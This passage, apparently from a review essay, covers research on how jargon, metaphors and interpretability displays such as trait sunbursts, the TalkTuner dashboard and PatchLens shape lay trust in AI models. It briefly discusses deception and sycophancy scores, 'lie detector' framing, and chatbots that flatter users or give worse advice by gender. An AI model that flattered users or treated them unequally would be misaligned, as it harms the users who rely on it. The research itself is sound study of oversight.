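All nine experiments used scientific topics, so applying their results to AI internals is again an inference. A comparable explanation of a language model's behavior would be "it refused the request because its refusal features were active." If researchers identified those features only by noticing that they respond when the model refuses, the explanation is close to circular. A reader who would notice the circularity in "it refused because it was in a refusing state" might assume that "features" supplies the missing mechanism. The explanation is much better if researchers have suppressed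 the features and watched the refusals stop, but readers can't tell from the sentence whether anyone has done this. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest, but did not test, that formulas and inscrutable graphics could have the same effect as jargon, and that language models might learn to add jargon to their explanations because readers respond well to it.

### Easy texts and confident readers

Replacing jargon with plain writing can make readers too ready to trust an explanation. In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) found that laypeople agreed more with the claims in popular science articles than with those in articles for experts, and were more confident in their own judgment of them. They call this the easiness effect. Readers seem to treat the ease of following a text as a sign that they are qualified to evaluate it, even though noticing what an argument leaves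 out takes much more knowledge than following it.

Besides being easier to read, popular articles tend to have fewer caveats and less about methods than expert ones, so the comparison does not show how much of the confidence comes from easy wording alone. Cruz and Lombrozo cite related work in which text without jargon made people more confident in their own understanding, and replacing plain words with jargon made them more willing to defer to experts. They found the effect on deference again in their own first three experiments. Deferring is often the better response, as when a legislator reads a technical paper on interpretability and decides to ask a specialist.

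Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts* should produce an easiness effect, because its sentences are short, its examples are familiar, and a reader can finish it without feeling lost. But Scharrer and colleagues used articles about scientific findings, so we can only infer that readers of the post would become too sure of their own opinion about Claude.

### Feeling that one understands

People also overrate how well they understand mechanisms in general. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it weaker for facts, procedures and stories than for devices. Someone who has used a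 zipper thousands of times knows what it does and can picture its parts, so they may not realize they can't explain how the slider joins the teeth until they're asked. Cruz and Lombrozo took their two remedies from research on this illusion.

Researchers have tested this illusion directly with AI explanations, unlike the effects of brain science and jargon. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) studied people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants saw explanations of single predictions that listed how much each input had contributed. They rated their understanding of the model, and their ratings fell after the researchers tested them on how it behaved more generally. Such lists describe how inputs affect an output but leave out the computations in between, so applying the result to readouts of internals requires an inference,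 though a fairly short one. The result is still a reason to treat people's ratings of their own understanding after using a tool like PatchLens as weak evidence that they understand the model.

An explanation may satisfy people even if it has no content. Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, built a prototype that gave nutrition advice. One group of users received no explanation, another received a real one, and a third received a justification that conveyed no information. Trust ratings were similar for the empty justifications and the real explanations. But the experiment had only 30 people across the three groups and could have missed all but a large difference, so it does not show that the two worked equally well. Cruz and Lombrozo also mention a finding that people feel they understand more when they merely expect an algorithm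 to be able to explain something. If this applies to interpretability, news that a company has a "microscope" for its models could make legislators feel better informed before they have seen any of its output.

An empty justification is the same whether the model is good or bad, so any trust it adds is unwarranted. Eiband and colleagues did not vary the quality of the advice, so their experiment cannot show whether the real explanations would have been any better at building warranted trust.

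### How jargon and simplicity mislead differently

Jargon and plain language can both mislead, but they affect different judgments. Jargon can make people overrate an explanation, though in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments it did so only when the explanation was nearly empty. When the explanation was complete, jargon made it harder to follow and no more satisfying. Plain language can make readers too confident in themselves. This is most likely to cause trouble when they can follow an explanation but then have to judge something beyond it, such as whether the model is safe.

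A dashboard that shows "Deception: low" could combine the problems of simple wording and jargon. The words are familiar, so a user may feel able to judge what they mean. But "deception" is only the researchers' name for what they measured, and the user has to assume that the measurement is sound.

When explanations contained no jargon, the lay readers in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments could tell that the circular ones were missing something. Plain language should therefore help people notice when a company has given no mechanism at all, but it will not help them notice a missing fact that leaves no visible gap. The follow-up questions worked because they asked for information that the circular explanations lacked. The public account of Claude's rhyming reads as complete, even though it doesn't say how many poems the researchers examined or in how many they found a plan. Readers are unlikely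 to think of asking for those numbers, because nothing in the text suggests that the numbers are missing.

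## Do metaphors and analogies change how far people trust AI?

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 endings to the sentence "AI is like…" from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. People most often compared AI to a tool, a brain or a search engine. Those whose metaphors made AI sound warm, competent or human-like tended to trust it more, as did those who compared it to a brain or a god. Those who called it a thief trusted it less. Demographics and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors raised this to 21 percent.

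Cheng and colleagues say these figures can't support causal conclusions. Someone may call AI a wise old friend because they already trust it. To find out whether a metaphor changes trust, researchers have to assign the metaphor each person hears. Several have done so, but they described chatbots, imaginary products and decision aids. None showed people a language model's internals, so their evidence on explanations of internals is indirect.

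### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2024 experiment that randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and account of how language models learn from data. Only one section differed, presenting the models as machines (how they generate text), tools (which tasks they suit) or companions (social partners with intentions). Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

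The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose by about half a point for both cognitive and emotional capacities and did not change for bodily ones. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers inferred more than they were told. Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings (4.95, compared with 4.47 without a video), which resembles the confidence readers gain from easy popular science articles.

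The group that saw the most mind in language models did not trust their outputs the most. Trust was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), with the other two groups in between. The only reliable difference reported was between the tool and companion groups, so it is unclear whether the tool video raised trust or the companion video lowered it.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants to measure reliance. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that divers can explore the city and then that diving there is completely banned. Participants chose the same answer as Theta about 75 percent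 of the time, and the rate barely varied between videos (74.4 to 76.6 percent).

The machine video did have a narrower effect. People who had watched it agreed with 87 percent of Theta's consistent answers but only 57 percent of its inconsistent ones, compared with 85 and 62 percent across all groups. It is hard to say whether this caution was appropriate, because Chen and colleagues varied consistency and correctness separately. Half of the inconsistent answers were right, so someone who rejected more of them would not necessarily score better. The video seems to have made people respond more strongly to inconsistency, which would help with a real model if its contradictions tend to accompany errors. This doesn't show that people could recognize the errors themselves, and participants overall agreed with more of Theta's incorrect answers (80 percent) than its correct ones (71 percent).

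The videos lasted several minutes, whereas many public descriptions of AI differ only in a few verbs. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested such wording on 954 people. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers or two drone systems, and wrote a human-like and a mechanical pitch for each product. The human-like pitches used verbs of thinking ("know", "decide"), acting or communicating, or biological terms such as "neurons". Each participant chose between the two products in a pair, one described in human-like terms and the other in mechanical terms.

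When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people picked the version described in human-like terms in 51 percent of 4,985 choices, a difference from an even split that could easily be chance. With so many choices, a large average preference would have shown up. But the effect varied by product. Human-like wording helped recommender systems and personal assistants, and in one of the two studies it hurt drones. For the second study, the researchers swapped the kinds of human-like wording between products, and recommenders and assistants still benefited, which suggests that the type of product mattered more than the type of wording.

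Participants had to choose one product even if they trusted neither. Many wrote that they had picked the lesser of two evils, usually the product that could do less damage if it failed. The experiment can therefore show which description people preferred, but not a change in trust that affected both products equally. Participants also never used the products, so Inie and colleagues could not measure reliance.

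### Toddlers, professionals and advanced models

Other descriptions set expectations about how good a system is, and their effects can reverse once people use it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues described a travel-booking chatbot as a "trained professional", a "shrewd travel executive", an "inexperienced teenager" or a "toddler". People had earlier rated the first two as competent, the last two as not competent, and the professional and the toddler as warm.

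In one study, 80 people read a description of a chatbot but never used it. Those who read a metaphor suggesting competence were much more willing to try the chatbot (2.95 against 1.50 on a five-point scale). Metaphors suggesting warmth also increased willingness, but by less (2.48 against 1.96).

In another, 140 people planned a trip with the chatbot, which was really a trained customer-service worker typing replies. The workers didn't know which metaphor each participant had read. Before the conversation, people expected the chatbot with a competent metaphor to be more usable. Afterward, they rated it as less usable and were less willing to keep using it:

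| | Competent metaphor | Less competent metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| Rated usability, after use | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Willingness to continue, after use | 3.42 | 4.25 |

Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge a system against what they expected. The system therefore impressed them when it was described as a "toddler" but not when it was described as a "professional." In another study with five metaphors, willingness to continue was 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the professional, with little difference among the three metaphors in between.

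None of these questions measured trust, and the chatbot always performed at a human level. A poor chatbot might disappoint even people who expected a toddler. The study still gives reason to worry about claims that people can't test for themselves. A traveler who hears that a chatbot is a professional will soon find out if it isn't, but a legislator who hears that a company can read its model's thoughts has no similar way to check, so the effects found before use may be more relevant.

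A flattering description of an AI system can also change how people respond to its output. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, gave 42 students a practice job interview and then asked them to rate some of their own answers for conciseness and anxiety. The students then read about the AI system that would supposedly rate them. Half read that a graduate student had built a basic model from 150 interview transcripts, and the others that Meta had built an advanced one, a deep neural network trained on 63 million news articles. In fact, researchers scored every interview by hand, using the same procedure for both groups.

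Students in the advanced group gave ratings closer to the system's (p = 0.007) and moved their earlier ratings further toward it (p = 0.004). They also said they were more willing to apply its advice in future interviews, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.044). Their stated trust was not significantly higher (p = 0.27), but with only 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

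It is reasonable to expect better output from a model with more data and a more experienced developer, but the students' deference was misplaced because the description was false. Chu and colleagues changed the developer, the algorithm, the data and an explicit "basic" or "advanced" label at once, so we can't tell which persuaded people.

### Weather forecasts and French trains

An analogy can also explain a specific fact about a system. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, examines whether analogies help people understand an accuracy figure. In the main experiment, 281 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right about seven of them. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75 percent accurate. A third group read the same figure and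 a comparison saying the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the figure nor the analogies measurably changed trust or reliance. But people who saw an analogy made fewer correct decisions (48 percent, compared with 55 percent with the figure alone and 54 percent with only the advice). Following the system every time would have given all three groups 70 percent.

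He suggests that the analogies made the chance of an error more vivid, so people trusted their own judgment when they should have deferred. One participant did write that the unpredictability of the weather helped them decide whether to take the advice. But if this were the main reason, people who saw analogies should have agreed with the system less often. The experiment did not detect such a drop, so the cause of the lower accuracy is less certain than the lower accuracy itself.

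Participants who were familiar with the subject of an analogy rated the analogy as more useful and said they understood the system better, but they did not rely on the system any differently. A follow-up in which 248 people each saw all three analogies had a similar result. Their familiarity averaged 5.1 on a six-point scale for weather forecasts and 1.7 for French trains, but they relied on the system about as much with either analogy. A writer who chooses an analogy because test readers like it may be improving only readers' sense that they understand the system.

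In another experiment, 280 people judged whether images of skin showed cancer with advice from an AI system. Some received explanations of the advice based on medical concepts, and some also received analogies that compared the role of those concepts to everyday facts. The analogies did not improve understanding of the concepts. About a quarter of the people who always saw them found them helpful, compared with about half of those who could open them on request. People who found the analogies helpful also trusted the system more, but this did not predict how they relied on it.

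The experiment leaves the average effect on trust unclear. The paper's text reports no significant difference between the groups, but its table shows one for trust in the developers' intentions (p = 0.002). The paper also warns that an analogy repeats any mistake in the explanation it is based on, and may make the mistake more persuasive because the analogy is more familiar. The same would be true of a simple comparison based on a false readout.

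### Why the results differ

These experiments changed different beliefs. Calling a chatbot a "companion" mainly tells people what kind of thing it is. That can lead them to credit it with intentions, but it gives them little reason to think its answer about Port Royal is right. The word "advanced" is a claim about quality, which people need to estimate when deciding whether to accept an answer. It makes sense that Chu and colleagues' description changed agreement while Chen and colleagues' companion video did not.

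An account of how a system works can also affect people by suggesting how it might fail. Someone who has just learned how a language model generates text may be less surprised when it contradicts itself, and quicker to treat the contradiction as a fault. This would explain why the machine video mattered only for inconsistent answers, though Chen and colleagues did not test this. Many metaphors also combine these messages. People may take "tool" to mean that something works and "companion" to mean only that it is good company, which could explain the difference in trust between those two groups.

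Stated trust and behavior also did not always change together. In Chen and colleagues' work, the tool and companion videos produced different levels of trust in one sample but almost equal reliance in the next. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, agreement changed without a measurable change in trust. Researchers who measure only one of the two could therefore miss a metaphor's effect or exaggerate its importance.

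None of the experiments compared a good system with a bad one under the same metaphor, so none tested whether the trust was warranted. A company can call either a good model or a bad one a "trained professional", just as it can give either a polished interface. A metaphor could still help indirectly if it led people to pay more attention to evidence that depends on the model's quality. Of these descriptions, only the machine video shows any sign of doing this.

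### Thoughts, microscopes, brain scans and lie detectors

Writers on interpretability describe "thoughts" inside a model and compare their methods to a microscope, a brain scan or a lie detector. The first metaphor describes the model, while the other three describe the tools researchers use to examine it. People who believe a company has a working lie detector should trust its model more after a clean result and less after an alarm. A study of the tool metaphors would therefore need to measure how much weight people give to the tool's results, as well as how much they trust the model.

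Each metaphor also carries assumptions about how much the researchers can see and how accurately they see it:

| Metaphor | What it implies about completeness | What it implies about accuracy | What researchers actually have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | Someone can follow the reasoning from start to finish | Each thought has a definite content, like a sentence | Patterns in activations, under names that the researchers chose |
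| Microscope | The view is small and leaves most things out | Whatever is in view appears as it really is | Often an approximation of the model, with known errors |
| Brain scan | One picture covers the whole organ | The image is of medical quality, though an expert must read it | Exact records of every activation, most of which nobody can interpret |
| Lie detector | It works on any statement | It gives a verdict that is usually right | A score that misses some cases and raises some false alarms |

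Chen, Inie, Khadpe, Chu, He and their colleagues did not test any of these metaphors as descriptions of an interpretability method, but some of their results come close to such a test, as do some of the experiments on brain science.

Inie and colleagues came closest to testing the word "thoughts" when they described products with verbs such as "know" and "decide". Participants favored the products described this way in 56.5 percent of choices about personal trust in the first study, but in 49.8 percent in the second, where the researchers applied the verbs to different products, so the verbs alone don't seem to make people trust a product. Inie and colleagues did not ask about a company's knowledge, so their results don't show whether a phrase like "tracing the thoughts" leads readers to believe that a company can follow everything its model does.

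The microscope metaphor conveys fairly well that the view is incomplete, because most people know that a slide holds only a tiny sample. But it gives readers no reason to ask whether researchers are examining an inexact copy, as they partly were in Anthropic's work on Claude.

The earlier experiments found that text about the brain can make an explanation more satisfying, but pictures of brains do little to persuade readers. In Inie and colleagues' studies, people chose the products described in biological terms 48 percent of the time when asked about personal trust. These results give little reason to expect that comparing a model to a brain will make people trust it more. They do not show whether people would believe a readout more readily if someone called it a brain scan.

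The brain-scan comparison is also unfair to interpretability, because researchers can record every number in a model exactly and change any of them to see what happens. No scanner allows this with a living brain. Researchers have difficulty working out what the numbers mean. Someone who hears "brain scan" may therefore underestimate how much researchers can measure and overestimate how much of it they understand.

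The term "lie detector" probably carries the greatest risk of false reassurance, because it implies that the tool can determine what an auditor wants to know, which is whether the model is being deceptive. A polygraph records signs such as pulse, breathing and sweating, which can also change when an honest person is nervous. A "deception" score can likewise respond to something that only accompanies deception. A person who takes the name literally will treat a low score as near proof of honesty.

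The name could also lead people to trust a good readout too little. One participant in He's study usually distrusted long-range weather forecasts, and so distrusted an AI system that had been compared to one. An auditor who considers polygraphs junk science might likewise dismiss a well-tested readout.

Researchers could test whether a metaphor changes how far people trust an AI model. They could show everyone the same clean result and error rates, call the method a "lie detector" for one group and a "statistical score" for another, and ask both groups how likely it is that the model has a hidden fault. The correct answer would be the same for both groups, so any difference between their estimates would come from the name.

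## What happens when people see or explore a model's activations?

A few research teams have shown readouts from a working model to people without specialist training. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether explanations of internals build warranted trust. The teams tested a chart of a chatbot's personality, a dashboard of what a chatbot infers about its user, and tools for exploring how a model predicts the next word. All the experiments used openly available models, because outsiders cannot read a closed model's activations.

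### A trait score worked by hand

The personality chart is the sunburst that Karny and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each score on it measures how far an activation extends along a trait's direction, which is the difference between two average activations. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the warm responses average (5, 3) and the cold ones (1, 0):

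v = (5, 3) − (1, 0) = (4, 3)

|v| = √(4² + 3²) = 5

Now suppose the instructions for a new chatbot produce the activation (3, 1). Its empathy score is the projection of that activation onto v:

(a · v) / |v| = (3 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 15 / 5 = 3

A chatbot with the activation (0, 5) would also score 3, because 0 × 4 + 5 × 3 is 15 as well. The two activations have little in common, but the score measures only the part of each that lies along the empathy direction.

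To draw the chart, the researchers divide each score by the highest one they could get from instructions written to be as empathetic as possible. If that highest score is 6, the new chatbot's score of 3 appears as 50 percent empathetic. This means it scored half as high as the most extreme instructions they tried, not that half of its replies will be empathetic.

Scores below zero appear on the chart as "unempathetic", but the formula does not ensure that zero is halfway between warm and cold. In this example, the average warm response scores 5.8 and the average cold one 0.8, so the midpoint is 3.3. The new chatbot, at 3, is slightly closer to the cold responses but still appears on the chart as empathetic. This is a reason to interpret the sign of a score carefully, as well as its size, though how much it matters in practice depends on where a model's typical activations lie.

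### A popular chart with little effect on behavior

In the 2025 study, 80 Americans each wrote instructions for a chatbot that would support people through difficult times. They guessed how strongly their chatbot would show each of eight traits, such as empathy or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Then 42 saw the sunburst for their chatbot, while the other 38 saw only a list of traits with definitions. Everyone could chat with their chatbot for ten minutes and revise its instructions.

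Afterward, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more than those who had not, at 5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.042). The gap was a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). But their trust did not rise measurably more than the other group's (p = 0.44). They already reported slightly higher trust before they saw the chart, so part of the gap may be a chance difference between the groups. The trust gap was also the only one of seven comparisons of survey answers after use to pass the researchers' threshold of 0.05, and one such result in seven would not be very surprising even if the chart had no effect.

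Karny and colleagues suggest that people trusted the chatbot more because they saw measurable evidence of how their instructions affected it, but that would not make the trust warranted. The study did not include a deliberately bad chatbot, so it cannot show whether the chart would have lowered anyone's trust in one.

The chart did not make people feel better able to predict unintended behavior either. They made their guesses about the traits before they saw the chart, so the study cannot show whether it would have made those guesses more accurate. The guesses rose and fell with the scores, but were too high or too low for 11 of the 15 trait labels that the researchers could analyze. People expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy.

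People with the chart rated it highly helpful (5.98 out of 7) and wanted to use it again (6.05). But they wrote about as many versions of their instructions as people without it (1.64 versus 1.58), and their final chatbots scored similarly on every trait. People's enthusiasm for the chart is therefore poor evidence that it helped them. The researchers suggest the task may have been too easy, since most sensible instructions for an emotional support chatbot would produce an acceptable one.

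Some scores on the chart were also much less reliable than others. To test them, the researchers had Claude write 25 sets of instructions for each trait, five at each of five strengths, and measured how closely the scores followed the intended strength. For five traits, including empathy and toxicity, the intended strength accounted for 73 to 90 percent of the variation in scores (R²). It accounted for a little over half for sycophancy and only 34 percent for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The chart still showed hallucination like every other trait, as a colored wedge with a percentage, and users deciding whether to believe the chatbot would probably look at that wedge first.

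Shorter instructions also produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a user who deleted a redundant sentence might have seen the chatbot's personality become more pronounced.

Even so, the chart sometimes gave a useful warning. One participant explicitly asked the chatbot for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that these were not a priority, and then received false information. A single case can't show how often such warnings are right, but this kind of evidence should lower a person's trust.

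### Live scores during a conversation

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) fixed several of these problems in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and six traits, leaving out hallucination. The intended strength of the instructions now accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in every score. They also asked people to judge the chatbot's traits both with and without the display.

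Each of the 246 participants had two ten-minute conversations, one with a standard assistant and one with a bolder chatbot willing to play any character. Nobody saw a display in the first conversation. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One group again had no display, one had a static sunburst computed from the chatbot's instructions, and one had a live sunburst that changed after every message. The live group also had a second panel that plotted one trait over the conversation, and alerts for the biggest swings. Before and after each conversation, people rated the chatbot on all six traits. Their error was the root-mean-square difference between these ratings and the scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1.

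People with either display had lower error than people without one (d = −0.36 on the main measure). An effect of that size means about 64 percent of people without a display had a larger error than the average person with one. The live display also did better than the static one (d = −0.32, p = 0.037). The displays helped most with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores changed more from one message to the next.

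A static chart can go out of date, and people differ in whether they notice. Participant P146 saw a chart that showed slight empathy but found the assistant "incredibly robotic and uncaring", and rated it −0.7. By then its empathy score had fallen to around −0.5, although the chart had not changed. Participant P234 used the chart to guide their ratings and called the assistant mildly sycophantic, even though its score had been strongly on the honest side for most of the conversation. P234 would probably have rated the assistant more accurately without the outdated chart.

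Only the people without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behavior. Their confidence rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046), and their trust rose by 0.27 (p = 0.014). Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays temper overconfidence. This is plausible, but a significant rise in one group and no significant rise in the others is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between groups. The result also makes the 2025 finding on trust look less secure, since this time trust rose among people who saw no display.

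### When the display is also the answer key

The main weakness of the 2026 study is its measure of accuracy. Karny and colleagues counted a rating as accurate if it was close to the model's trait score, and the display showed people those same scores. Someone who copied the displayed scores would therefore appear well calibrated even if the scores were unrelated to the chatbot's behavior.

The largest improvement came where copying was easiest. Before the conversation, people filled in the form with the chart beside it, and the researchers compared their ratings with the scores on that chart:

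| When people rated the chatbot | Scores used as the answer key | Effect of having a display (d) | Live display compared with static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | From the instructions alone | −0.49 | Both showed the same chart |
| After the conversation | From the instructions alone | −0.34 | No measurable difference |
| After the conversation | At the last message | −0.35 | No measurable difference |
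| After the conversation | Average over the conversation | −0.36 | Live display better |

The researchers describe the comparison before the conversation as mainly a check that people understood the chart. They reject the objection for the ratings made afterward. They argue that participants had to judge the chatbot over the whole conversation and no single chart contained that answer, so people had to combine what they saw into their own mental model.

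The results give this reply some support. The last chart the live group saw showed the scores at the last message. If people in that group had simply copied it, their ratings should have matched those scores much better than the static-chart group's ratings did, but they did not. P146's rating also moved toward scores they had never seen, which suggests that the empathy score had some connection to the text of the replies.

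But the reply only rules out copying a single chart. Someone could watch a wedge for ten messages and report roughly where it usually was while knowing only what the display had shown. We can call that person better calibrated to the chatbot's behavior only if we know that the scores describe that behavior. The high R² values show that the scores follow the strength of a trait in the chatbot's instructions. Three people then checked 60 sets of instructions and agreed with the intended strength to within about one point out of ten, but they did not rate the chatbot's replies.

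Participant P224 asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. P224 ignored the live display, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible empathy rating, +1. The chatbot's empathy score was negative after every message and averaged −0.38. Even if P224's ratings of the other five traits had matched the chatbot's scores exactly, this disagreement would have given P224 an error of 0.56.

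Karny and colleagues present this as a large mistake, though they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. They argue that activations can reveal what the text doesn't, such as a tendency to flatter the user that isn't apparent from the reply. That argument is reasonable for sycophancy, since a user may not know that a flattering answer is false, but it is weaker for empathy, which people ordinarily judge from how someone responds to them. If the negative score had predicted that the chatbot would later turn cold or give careless advice, P224 would have missed something important. Without such evidence, the score is at least as likely to be wrong as P224 is.

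The subject of the conversation may also have affected the score. The researchers calculate the score at the last token of the user's message, before the chatbot has written a reply. P146's assistant became "unempathetic" when P146 asked about retirement accounts. P229 asked about national politics and retirement savings, saw the scores swing, and lowered their empathy rating from +0.4 to −0.4. The researchers count this as good calibration. But a plain answer to a question about savings isn't necessarily cold, and P229 may have learned from the display to think it was.

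Other work on trait directions adds reasons for doubt. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive these directions from questionnaires, trait descriptions or the end of a response, so a direction might capture the style in which a model expresses a trait rather than a pattern of behavior. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that such directions detect personality well. Pushing a model's activations along them reliably changed its answers to forced-choice questions but had limited influence on open-ended text. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies a similar method to altruism, finds that a model's words and choices can diverge when its activations are pushed this way. These results show that the direction behind a score can track a trait in one setting without controlling what the model does in another, but they do not show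 that the scores in the chatbot study were wrong, since changing a model's behavior is harder than reading a trait from its activations.

A display could reduce error by teaching people how to use the scale. If the scores were typically about 0.4 in size, a person who rated every trait as zero would have an error of about 0.4. Participants' average error was 0.6 to 0.7 in the conversation without a display. So someone who learned only that most wedges on the chart are short could do much better by giving less extreme ratings.

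Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing some people a display from a different conversation. If those people moved their ratings toward the false scores as readily as others moved toward the real ones, the display would be persuading people whether or not it was accurate. Independent readers could also rate the replies without seeing any scores, giving a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the display. This matters in practice because, as Karny and colleagues warn, a company could understate its chatbot's sycophancy on such a chart to make the chatbot look safer.

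### A dashboard of what the chatbot assumes about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a readout that users could check against what they knew about themselves. The prototype, TalkTuner, shows a chatbot's running estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage. The estimates come from linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to sort activations into categories. The researchers trained the probes on thousands of conversations in which language models played different kinds of user. The best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time on similar conversations held out from training.

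The probes did considerably worse with real people. Nineteen participants asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six exchanges, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average. Over the whole conversation, it was right more often for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent). Users could not see either gap from the percentages on the dashboard.

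A readout that is wrong about the user can still correctly show what the model assumes about them. One man saw that the dashboard had wrongly classified him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses, so the readout matched the assumption behind the advice. Chen and colleagues saw this happen several times. They also tested whether the readouts were connected to the chatbot's answers by pushing its activations toward one category or another. When they used the same directions as the dashboard, GPT-4 correctly matched answers to settings in 80 to 93 percent of cases. When they used a separate set of directions, which they had trained for the dashboard's controls, it did so in 93 to 100 percent.

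The controls let participants run similar tests themselves. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and received a plan for eight days. Three participants got longer, more detailed answers after telling the system they were male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings that produced a better answer did not match her own profile. Nearly half of the participants found biased responses.

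In interviews, participants said they trusted the chatbot more when its picture of them was correct, and ten linked their trust to the accuracy of that picture. Discovering stereotypes often lowered their trust. Chen and colleagues say that users "calibrated trust", but some of these changes in trust are better founded than others. A correct guess about someone's age is a reason to expect suitable clothing advice, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot's facts are right. One participant seems to have generalized from a correct guess to the chatbot as a whole, trusting it more for having "a correct opinion on me".

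The falls in trust are closer to Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust. A participant who changed the gender setting and got a worse answer had evidence about whether the chatbot treats people equally. A fairer chatbot would not have produced that evidence, so the participant's trust would presumably have stayed higher. The study did not include a fairer chatbot for comparison, and it measured changes in trust through interviews, mostly with students and researchers in scientific or technical fields. It still suggests that users learn more from a readout when they can change it and see how the output changes.

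The mere existence of a readout could also be comforting. Six participants thought the chatbot's picture of them partly resembled the way people size each other up, and one of them found this "very reassuring". This participant was reacting to the idea that a chatbot has a model of its user, but a chatbot that used such a model to give women worse advice would have one too. Others reacted negatively, with five describing such inferences as uncomfortable to see and seven worrying about their privacy.

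### Learning by exploring

Some tools try to teach people how a language model works in general, without scoring any particular trait. Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2, a small language model, in the user's browser. It shows the numbers for each token as they pass through the layers, and users can type their own text and change how the model picks the next word. The tool's paper, *Transformer Explainer* (2024), reports an experiment in which 90 people with little knowledge of AI studied the tool, a popular blog post or a popular video series, then took a seven-question quiz.

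People who used the tool answered 73.3 percent of the questions correctly, significantly more than those who read the blog or watched the videos. They did better than the blog readers on questions about how a model turns probabilities into words, a process that helps explain why the same question can get different answers. Video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as the tool users did, but their quiz scores were as low as the blog readers'. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth. One viewer admitted not remembering the details during the quiz.

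Lincroft and colleagues compared Transformer Explainer with PatchLens, their own tool for reading and swapping activations. They assigned 61 people without formal training in AI to one of the two tools, then asked them 13 questions. PatchLens users got 7.44 right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so the result is inconclusive, though it rules out a large advantage for PatchLens. One question depended on the word "weights", which PatchLens does not teach. Excluding that question narrowed the gap to 0.91 questions.

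The two groups rated their own understanding almost equally (3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer), although PatchLens users answered 57 percent of the questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users answered 67 percent. Two of the topics on which PatchLens users did worst and most overrated themselves are very important for trust: the difference between a model being confident and being correct, and the difference between producing an answer and retrieving it. The researchers didn't test these topics separately, and each had only one or two questions, so the pattern is only suggestive. But reading a model's intermediate words evidently doesn't guarantee that people learn when to doubt its answers.

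PatchLens got people to explore. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 people who used Transformer Explainer. Several adapted the tutorial's examples to their own interests. One checked whether the model could name a favorite pet it had never been told about. PatchLens users also found the work less mentally demanding than Transformer Explainer users did, although many had trouble operating the interface.

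People who choose their own prompts may not recognize a failure. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a researcher learns something when a patched activation leaves the output unchanged, but a beginner can't tell whether the tool has broken, the prompt was badly chosen, or the result means something. In an earlier workshop, they taught the logit lens to 13 philosophy students, and several attributed any trust they had in the method to the instructors. Such trust would persist even if the tool were faulty, as long as the instructors were good. A few students became less confident that they understood language models. The researchers interpret this as a healthy correction, because the same students were making competent observations.

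Evidence from other interactive lessons is mixed. According to Lincroft and colleagues, users of TransforLearn, another visual tutorial, answered most conceptual questions more accurately than people who read a blog. They also summarize a study by Zhao and colleagues, which compared interactive lessons with static versions and with no lesson. The interactive lessons improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. Scores for understanding language models fell in every group, including the one with no lesson, so the lessons can't be the whole cause.

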